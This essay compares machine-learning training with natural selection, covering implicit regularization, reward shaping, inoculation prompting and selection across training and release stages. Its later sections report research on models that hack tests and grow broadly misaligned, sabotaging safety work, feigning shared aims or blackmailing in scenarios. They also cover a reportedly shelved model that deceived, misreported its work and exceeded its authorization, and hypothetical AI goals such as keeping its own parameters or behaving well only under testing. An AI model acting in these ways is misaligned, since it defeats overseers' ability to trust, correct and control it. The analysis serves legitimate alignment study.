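In stochastic gradient descent, which works through the data in small batches, the program does contain a loss, but the parameters don't quite follow its slope, because each step has a finite length and the slope changes along the way. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the combined effect of one pass through the data. Averaged over every order in which the batches could come, the parameters stay close to the path of continuous descent on a modified loss:

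C̃(ω) = C(ω) + (ε/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Ĉₖ(ω)‖²

Here ω is the list of parameters, C is the written loss, ε is the step size, m is the number of batches and Ĉₖ is the loss on batch k. The second term penalizes parameter values where individual batches have steep slopes, even if those slopes cancel out across batches. The earlier *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) covers gradient descent on all the data at once, where the penalty is (ε/4)‖∇C‖².

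For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might train on two batches with losses 3θ²/2 and (θ − 4)²/2. The average loss is lowest at θ = 1, where the slopes are 3 and −3. With a step size of 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at about 0.93. Following the steps gives nearly the same answer. One order of the batches takes θ to 0.63θ + 0.40 and the other to 0.63θ + 0.28, so the average result of a pass is 0.63θ + 0.34, which leaves θ unchanged at about 0.92. The formula for the modified loss is slightly off because it ignores higher powers of the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the two answers differ by less than 0.001.

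So the run settles, on average, somewhere other than where the written loss is lowest. To see whether the penalty matters in real networks, Smith and colleagues added it to the loss explicitly and trained with small steps, which produce little of it on their own. The networks did better on new data. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. Networks usually do worse on new data when trained on large batches than on small ones. An explicit penalty on the slopes of small subsets of each large batch made up the difference, while some rival penalties did not. The benefit disappeared as the subsets approached the size of the whole batch. Both experiments change one supposed cause and observe the result, much like stopping a heart's pumping while keeping its sound.

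The formula describes the average run, not any single run, and it assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches is small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, since there are usually many batches. In 2018, Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto had reached a related conclusion by treating the variation between batches as random noise. They argued that the function stochastic gradient descent minimizes on average is generally not the loss used to compute the slopes. Smith and colleagues object that analyses of this type assume the program draws each batch at random from the full data, although in practice it usually goes through every example once before repeating any.

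The criterion is still not arbitrary. The step size and the batches are in the program, so an engineer can write down the modified loss before the run and use it to make predictions that could fail, such as 0.93 instead of 1. But she has to read the whole training loop, just as someone studying Ofria's digital organisms had to look beyond the test he wrote.

### Ties and interchangeable rewards

Wherever a network fits every training example perfectly, every batch has a slope of zero, so the penalty disappears. Smith and colleagues note that if the network can reach such a fit, the written loss and the modified loss have the same lowest points. A large network usually has many of these points, and each loss has the same value at all of them.

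Some of these ties are harmless. If a network's output is θ₁θ₂x, then the parameters (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same output for every input. Other ties matter as soon as the network meets something new. Suppose every cat in the training photographs is on a sofa and no dog is. A very simple network gives each photograph a score of

θ₁ × (cat's face) + θ₂ × (sofa),

where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The loss is half the squared difference between this score and 2 for cats or 0 for dogs. Any parameters with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit the training photographs perfectly. But with (2, 0) the network gives a cat on a lawn the full score of 2, while with (0, 2) it gives that cat 0 and an empty sofa 2.

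The update rule and the starting point determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. The loss has the same slope in both parameters at every step, so they move by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). How much the network relies on sofas therefore depends on its initial values, which engineers usually choose at random.

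This resembles the problem of the heart's pumping and thumping, but the causal test gives a different answer. A heart that thumped without pumping would have killed its owner, whereas a network that responded only to sofas would have done as well in training as one that responded only to faces. Training selected for a total of 2, however the parameters produced it. So the criterion is definite, but it doesn't settle whether the network's target is cats or sofas. The range of possible targets is still limited, since a network that responded to lawns would have scored badly, and adding a few photographs of cats outdoors would narrow it further.

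Rewards also have this problem, because different rewards can make the same behaviour best. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that an engineer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ, without changing which behaviour is best. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot can reach a door through a hall, which earns it 5 at the end, or through a yard, which earns it 3. Let Φ be 10 in the yard and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gains 10 on entering the yard and loses 10 on leaving it, so the totals are still 5 and 3. Someone who saw only the reward for entering the yard might think the engineer wanted the robot there. Joar Skalse and colleagues have since worked out more generally which changes to a reward preserve the best behaviour.

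If the criterion is a ranking of complete routes, the two rewards express the same criterion. But if training stops early, the result can depend on which of them is in the code. A robot that learns about the bonus for entering the yard before it learns about the penalty for leaving will prefer the yard for a while, and it will keep that preference if the engineer stops training at that point.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cautiously concludes that rewards learned from people, like those of OpenAI's reward model, may be better treated as aids to training than as specifications of what a system should optimize. The paper notes that its conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

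### Reward as criterion and reward as target

A program for reinforcement learning usually can't calculate the slope of the reward. If the reward is 1 when a piece of software passes its tests and 0 when it fails, no small change to the software has a meaningful slope. Policy-gradient methods take the slope of something else, the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the action it chose, and multiply it by the reward:

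θ_new = θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and R is the reward that follows. Suppose action A has reward 1 and action B has reward 0. Each time the system tries A, the update makes A more probable, and when it tries B, nothing changes. On average these updates follow the gradient of expected reward upward, so expected reward is an objective function for the process even though the program never differentiates the reward. But a third action with reward 100 has no effect on the run if the system never tries it.

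In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner used this point against the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would rather receive the reward and skip the pizza. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not concern reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

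The essay drew strong disagreement. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks whether anyone has proofs either way. Some critics cite reward hacking, in which language models score well without doing what the engineer wanted, for example by writing software that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Turner's defenders reply that finding an unintended way to pass the tests is not the same as pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Because both motives can produce the same software, the hacking alone doesn't show which one the model has.

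One reader suggested that the two sides were discussing different things, since reward can be what training optimizes without being what the trained system optimizes. This is the distinction between a criterion and a target. Turner's essay doesn't deny that training has a criterion, since it recommends thinking about past reinforcement in addition to selection for high reward. If he is right, the regress argument is no stronger, but the etiological account has to explain how a system's target depends on a criterion that may differ from it. Evolution raises the same difficulty, since the drives it favoured are not desires for offspring as such.

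### The same answers and different dispositions

Several experiments since 2025 show that two training runs that reward the same answers can produce dissimilar models. This suggests that the score alone does not determine a model's target.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems and a prompt encouraging it to hack the tests. They discarded the hacks, removed the prompt, and trained models on the remaining solutions. These were all honest, so scoring the answers alone would have revealed no problem. Yet this training made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less afterwards. But each model hacked more after this training than after standard training, which kept the original prompt.

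In the online discussion of the experiment, one of the researchers said they had sampled ten solutions per problem and ended with only 146 examples, many of which she checked by hand. The answers were clean, but the reasoning before them was less so. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noticed that one of the tests was wrong. The training loss covered this reasoning as well as the answers, so the updates made both more probable. On this explanation, the run followed its written loss but didn't match the description "trained only on honest answers", which left out most of the text. Training on the answers alone would be a good test of this explanation, as the researcher agreed.

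Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. Another participant thought this went too far, because the gradient points towards whatever change would most easily make the same words more probable, and that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that first produced them.

The effect can also be helpful. Azarbal describes a method that generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on them under a more tolerant prompt. A related method, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad answers in the training data and adds an instruction to produce them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every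 training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This is consistent with how the loss is calculated. When the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 99 percent, the loss falls to about 0.01, leaving almost nothing to reduce. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

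In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a correlation like the one between cats and sofas. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. A model trained normally lost accuracy because it relied on ambiance. A model trained on the same reviews and scores, but with prompts telling it to score ambiance highly, recovered most of the lost accuracy when tested without the instruction.

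An engineer can partly predict which instructions will work. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, no instruction brought out any hacking, so the measure couldn't help choose between them. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

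### Is the misalignment a thump?

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious version of the problem in models trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that could be hacked. The models that learned to hack also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behaviour in general. When a prompt told the models that hacking was acceptable, they still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

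In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this pattern with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so the model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They then scored each model's average misalignment in simulated conversations and in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Five runs with no precautions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs whose prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored much like runs that had never learned to hack.

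The misalignment could be a by-product of selection, like the heart's thump. The tests rewarded hacking and did not check for blackmail, and the inoculated runs show that a model can hack without becoming broadly misaligned. If so, there was selection of misaligned models, but selection only for hacking.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the added sentence may have changed what helped a model score well. If a model treats hacking as forbidden, a general willingness to do forbidden things could help it hack, and training would then select for that willingness. Once the prompt permits hacking, the willingness would give no advantage, much as the finches' deep beaks helped only while the large seeds lasted. We could test this by suppressing the willingness during an ordinary run and seeing whether the model learns to hack more slowly. Both accounts are causal claims about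 the same process, and at most one is right about a given run, so our uncertainty doesn't make the criterion arbitrary.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers about hacking were then favourable, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, all higher than those of the models that had never seen the documents. A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, had the intended effect once the model learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one, though they tested only one model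 and one set of tasks.

The starting model seems to matter in other ways too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Training on some of the exploits increased the tendency to use others much more in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Jose and Stastny mention that when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results, inoculation had no measurable benefit for the models they tested.

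Even where inoculation works, the model may retain behavior that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked its name in the format of those 90 questions, the model answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave the name in at most 1 percent of their answers without that instruction, but nearly every time with it. Many also gave the name after "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

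The effect was weaker when a model trained on its own answers, as it does in most reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with an instruction while training it to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When they later gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and about 22 percent if it had trained on another model's.

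Under the criterion "adopt an unexpected character when told to", an instruction to avoid unexpected characters should make the Hitler answers less likely. But no training example contained that instruction, so the loss did not depend on how the model responded to it, just as the loss on the cat photographs did not depend on how the model handled cats on lawns.

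## Who decides which causes and stages belong to the selection process?

We must settle what belongs to a process before we can ask what it selects for. In machine learning, the process could be a single run of gradient descent, from the first update to the last, or it could also include the stages in which companies compare training runs, discard some of them, and test the winner before releasing it. Biologists face a similar choice, because many things affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Lewens (2010) argues in *The natures of selection* that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness, and that any account of the nature of selection is therefore arbitrary. If he is right, an observer who can't choose a criterion directly might still choose one indirectly, by deciding what to count as the process.

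### The diseases that never arrived

Lewens argues that Sober uses "selection" ambiguously, sometimes to mean variation in fitness and sometimes to mean selection for a property. These usually occur together, but in a simple case one can occur without the other.

Suppose a population contains two types. The first resists cholera and smallpox, and the second resists malaria. One of the three diseases, each equally likely, will arrive and kill everyone who can't resist it. The first type has a two-thirds chance of surviving and the second has a one-third chance, so the first is twice as fit. Then malaria arrives. The first type dies out, and the second survives because it resists malaria. Variation in fitness favoured the first type, but there was selection for malaria resistance, which only the second type had.

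Sober treats fitness as something like life expectancy, which takes account of all the accidents and illnesses a person might have, including the many she never has. Selection for a property, by contrast, requires the property to affect who survives. Resistance to smallpox can't do that where nobody catches smallpox.

One could say that the first type was fitter but unlucky, like the plant that hail killed before it left any seedlings. But the hail would have killed any plant in its way, while malaria killed only those who lacked resistance. A biologist who arrived later and knew nothing about the other two diseases would probably call this a clear case of natural selection. Whether she is right depends on how we treat the arrival of malaria. The two types have fitnesses of 0 and 1 if it is part of the background, and 2/3 and 1/3 if it is one of the chance events that fitness averages over.

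The chance of surviving depends on how likely each disease was, and what saved the survivors depends on how malaria works, so neither way of counting makes the criterion "whatever survived". The etiological account is about what saved the survivors. Resisting malaria can therefore be a function of the trait that provides the resistance, because it kept the second type alive, while resisting smallpox never helped anyone in this population.

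### An advantage that depends on numbers

Lewens's other case involves two types with the same average number of offspring. One type always leaves two. The other leaves one or three, with equal chances. Suppose there are two organisms of each type. The steady type leaves four offspring in total, while the variable type leaves two, four or six, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The steady type's share of the next generation is then 4/6, 4/8 or 4/10. Its expected share is

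(1/4 × 0.667) + (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.4) = 0.52,

so it tends to become more common. When the variable type does badly, the steady type gains 17 percentage points, and when the variable type does well, it loses only 10.

The effect weakens as the population grows. The steady type's expected share is about 0.503 with ten organisms of each type and about 0.5003 with a hundred of each. This makes the case hard to classify. Selection is supposed to push a population in a particular direction, while drift scatters small populations and has little effect on large ones. The steady type's advantage has a direction, like selection, but nearly disappears in a large population, like drift. Lewens concludes that we can't separate selection from drift in the way Sober hopes.

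We could say that the steady type is fitter in a population of four, which makes population size a contributor to fitness. Or we could say that the types are equally fit and that the small population produced the difference. *Taming fitness*, by Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, gives a reason to be wary of the second description. A fair die and a die that lands only on one or six both average 3.5, so the average doesn't fully describe how either die is disposed to fall. Similarly, "two offspring on average" leaves out a difference between the steady and variable types that exists in a population of any size.

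That difference has the same effects whatever we call it. Making the variable type steadier would reduce its disadvantage, and so would enlarging the population. If steadiness became common in a lineage of small populations because of this advantage, an etiological theorist could accept steadiness as a function without deciding whether to call the cause selection or drift.

### Two descriptions of the same field

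Doulcier and colleagues warn that if biologists are allowed to use inconsistent definitions of fitness for practical reasons, two of them could have all the relevant information about a population and still disagree about whether natural selection is occurring in it. They find this possibility "deeply disconcerting". The warning doesn't describe an actual dispute, but two of the three researchers later constructed an example that fits it.

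In the example, from Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness*, there are ten organisms of type A and ten of type B. Half of each type live where nutrients are plentiful, and the other half live where they are scarce. The average numbers of offspring are:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich ground | 10 | 6 |
| Poor ground | 6 | 10 |
| Whole field | 8 | 8 |

A biologist who treats rich and poor ground as two environments finds selection in both, in opposite directions. Another biologist, who treats the field as one environment where nutrients vary, finds no selection. Neither has made a statistical mistake, because each kind of ground has the same number of organisms of each type, and an organism's type doesn't affect where it ends up.

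Dividing the field further doesn't help. On rich ground, organisms of type A left between 9 and 11 offspring, so some other condition, such as shade, may have differed among them. If we divide the ground by shade and then by everything else that matters, each organism eventually has its own environment, with no other organism there to compare it with.

Takacs and Bourrat mainly criticize the philosopher Marshall Abrams, who stops dividing the environment earlier. He counts only conditions that members of the population are likely to meet repeatedly, and above that vague limit he lets researchers divide the environment however suits their goals. In his view, the causal relations exist however we describe the population, and each description picks out some of them. Takacs and Bourrat object that a trait ought to be either adaptive or not, whichever description a researcher prefers.

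Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey avoid the choice by defining an organism's fitness over all the lives that it and its descendants could have led. In the example, this makes A and B equally fit, as they are across the whole field. But it hides that each type does better on one kind of ground. A measure for the infinitely long run may also be of little use to a conservationist interested in the next hundred generations. Doulcier and colleagues add that averaging over environments isn't valid when a change can't be reversed. If the field is about to lose its nutrients permanently, A's success on rich ground shouldn't raise our estimate of its prospects.

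Takacs and Bourrat say that the two biologists' descriptions make inconsistent predictions about what would happen if nutrient levels changed, but the figures don't conflict. Suppose three quarters of the ground is rich next year. A should then average 9 offspring and B 7, according to the first two rows of the table. The third row is an average for a field that was half rich, and it can be calculated from the other two. It predicts a tie next year only if we assume that it also applies to a different mixture of ground.

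The answer to "does selection occur here?" differs depending on whether the question means "does either type have an advantage anywhere?" or "does either type have an advantage overall?" The same choice arises for the dark moths whose colour saved twelve of them from birds and caused four to overheat. Lewens may be right that nothing obliges us to use the word "selection" for one kind of advantage and not the other. But it doesn't follow that we can also choose how many moths were saved from birds.

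An observer's choice of boundary must also be limited, or it could reintroduce post-hoc criteria. Someone could count only the deaths in which a bird ate a pale moth and missed a dark one, and conclude that the process favours dark moths. By choosing other deaths, they could equally conclude that it favours pale moths, or moths with torn wings. To prevent this, the process must meet the condition that already applies to its criterion. We must be able to say what belongs to the process without knowing which variants survived. "Deaths caused by birds" and "rich ground" meet this condition, but "the deaths that helped dark moths" doesn't.

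### Choosing among training runs

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters but usually not its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size and the number of layers. Engineers often train several networks with different hyperparameters and keep the one that does best on examples left out of training. They also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and don't always pick the last one. A company then decides whether to release the result. Each of these choices keeps some variants and discards others because of their properties, so each is a further stage of selection outside gradient descent.

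The number of runs limits how strongly such a stage can select. Choosing one of 16 runs supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, as much as the answers to four yes-or-no questions. If a property appears by chance in one run out of 16, a batch of 16 runs has a 64 percent chance of including at least one with that property. If it appears in one run out of a million, the chance is only about 16 in a million, and careful choosing can't improve it. By comparison, the labels on 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, can supply up to 10,000 bits to gradient descent.

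Four bits can still matter when training leaves only a few possibilities open. In the face-and-sofa network, for example, training fixed only the total, θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, and the starting values determined how much went to θ₁, the weight on a cat's face. Suppose the final values of θ₁ follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An engineer trains 16 of these networks and keeps the one that does best on photographs of cats outdoors, for which θ₁ should be 2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will typically have a θ₁ of about 1.44.

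She has selected for relying on faces, but her choice is a much weaker form of selection than training. If she had added the outdoor photographs to the training set, gradient descent would have moved θ₁ all the way to 2.

Repetition makes outer selection stronger. If the engineer makes 16 slightly different copies of the winner, chooses the best of those, and does this for five rounds in total, she can supply up to 20 bits, as much as one choice among about a million networks. Something similar can happen over several generations of a commercial model, when each new version reuses data, settings and sometimes parameters from the last one.

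Where we draw the boundary of the selection process affects what counts as a mistake. The winning network gives a cat on a lawn a score of 1.44. Gradient descent gives us no reason to call this an error, because the training photographs included no cats on lawns. But if the engineer's choice among the 16 networks is also part of the process, the score is too low.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

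A recent decision at OpenAI shows that an outer stage can have a criterion that appears in no loss function. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites a Wall Street Journal report from September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests of whether it followed human intent, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

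Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it described its work to users. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

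OpenAI may have rewarded some of the behaviour it wanted during training. But people decided separately not to release Astra after judging its test results, and no update rule used their judgment to change the model's parameters. Jain described a standard that other models could meet or fail, so the criterion wasn't just "whatever gets released". Her description implies that Astra would have had a better chance of release if it had asked permission more often and reported its actions accurately.

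Such a standard resembles Rosenberg's passive filter, because it removes whatever falls below a threshold and doesn't rank the rest. A single pass-or-fail decision is also weak, since it supplies at most one bit on average. Applying the standard is still more than sorting marbles, because the result affects which models people copy. A released model runs as many copies for many users, and its developers may build the next version from it.

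A rejected model can have successors too. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model. If it changes the model and repeats the tests until some version passes, selection by the tests will become stronger, and any weaknesses in the tests will matter more. Suppose each new version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing because the tests fail to detect its deception. The chance that at least one of seven versions would pass this way is 52 percent. The process would then favour models that behave well during tests, much as Ofria's screening favoured organisms that replicated slowly only while he was measuring them.

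The two kinds of selection can also work in opposite directions. OpenAI hadn't yet established what made the model overstep its limits, but suppose that a habit of pressing on doubles a variant's chance of doing well in training and halves its chance of release. The habit then makes no difference to a variant's chance of getting through both stages, just as A and B are equal over the whole field. The claim that selection neither favoured nor opposed pressing on would be true of the two stages together but false of either one alone.

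### The behavioral selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model for reasoning about such processes. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations in the system that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces has consequences that lead to the pattern being selected. For example, a pattern that makes a model check its software before submitting it will gain influence if the checked software passes more tests and passing earns reward. To predict which patterns will gain influence, one traces the causes from behaviour through its consequences to selection.

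Anyone who uses the model therefore has to specify which consequences matter. Reward is an obvious one, but a developer's choice of checkpoint or decision about release can matter for the same reason. A pattern that earns reward but alarms safety testers does well in an analysis that ends with training, but badly in one that continues to release.

The model doesn't lead to a single prediction about what the AI system will want, because several kinds of motivation could produce behaviour that does well. A system might want reward itself. It might want something else, and perform well because it expects that being selected will help it get that later. Or it might have no interest in selection, but have a collection of drives, such as a liking for tidy code and a dislike of failed tests, that happen to produce high scores.

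Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a broader version of the first possibility. It calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that doesn't require unnecessary instrumental reasoning (working out how one thing will help to achieve another). It argues that the same considerations make other goals closely connected with selection plausible. For instance, a system could want a high score, or want developers to keep its current parameters. These goals lead to the same behaviour if developers always keep the highest scorer, but not when a high score would make the developers suspicious. The boundary of the process can therefore matter to the trained system's motives as well as to how an observer describes the process.

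A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Extra stages reduce this uncertainty only if the possible motives lead to different behaviour in at least one of those stages. The outdoor photographs could distinguish networks that relied on faces from networks that relied on sofas, but an indoor test with the usual sofas could not. According to the post, the model also leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation. If an AI system changes its aims after reconsidering them, tracing what its past behaviour led to may not reveal the change.

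### Different stages, different questions

An obvious reply to Lewens is that each stage has its own definite criterion, so choosing a stage is just choosing which question to ask. A university might admit students by a mathematics exam followed by an interview. If someone asks what it selected a student for, "mathematics" is right for the exam, and "talking well about mathematics" may be right for the interview. The person asking can choose which stage to ask about, but her choice doesn't change what the examiners rewarded.

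This works well for the organisms on rich and poor ground, the 16 networks and GPT-6.1 Astra. It also works for the population that caught malaria, even though that case involves only one stage, because "Which type was more likely to survive?" and "Which trait saved the survivors?" have different answers.

It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know the target of a particular system. On the etiological account, the criterion determines the target, so if different questions lead to different criteria, they could also give the same network different targets. Whether the network has made a mistake about the cat on the lawn would then depend on which question we asked.

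Wright's formula, that a thing is there because it does something, suggests how to choose which stages to count. The winning network is in use today partly because gradient descent made its parameters add up to 2, and partly because it did better than 15 others on outdoor cats. Both stages help explain why it is there, so both belong to its history, and an observer who left out the second would omit a real cause. On this view, the network's score for the cat on the lawn is too low, whatever the observer is interested in.

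Under the same rule, the September decision gave GPT-6.1 Astra no target of staying within its authorization, because a test that a model fails can't explain why the model exists. This is awkward, since OpenAI had good reason to reject Astra for exceeding its authorization. Earlier versions may have passed similar tests, however, and if Astra descends from them, it could inherit the target, as a diseased heart inherits the function of pumping. That depends on how much the earlier versions contributed to Astra and on what counts as a lineage of models. Biologists can usually trace lineages through reproduction, but an AI model may share its training data with one predecessor and its design with another, so it's less clear which of them are its ancestors.

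Another difficulty is that a system may pass through stages that favour different things. A peacock's tail attracts mates but makes it harder for the bird to escape predators. Biologists describe attracting mates as the tail's function and the loss of speed as a drawback. A released model might likewise have passed one stage that favoured finishing tasks and another that favoured asking permission. Its target could then be to finish tasks within the limits of its permission, but the history might not determine exactly what it should do when finishing a task conflicts with asking permission. The causal facts would still rule out many answers, such as ignoring the user altogether.

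We could also keep adding stages. After release, customers choose among models, investors choose among companies, and governments may restrict some of both. As the process gets larger, its criterion becomes harder to summarize in a way that helps predict the outcome, and "whatever is still in use" starts to look like the best short description. But the later stages don't have to determine the criteria of the earlier ones. The engineer's two-parameter run was heading for (0, 0) before her money ran out, and it would still have been heading there if she had found another investor. Similarly, if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, that wouldn't have changed which parameters its training had favoured.
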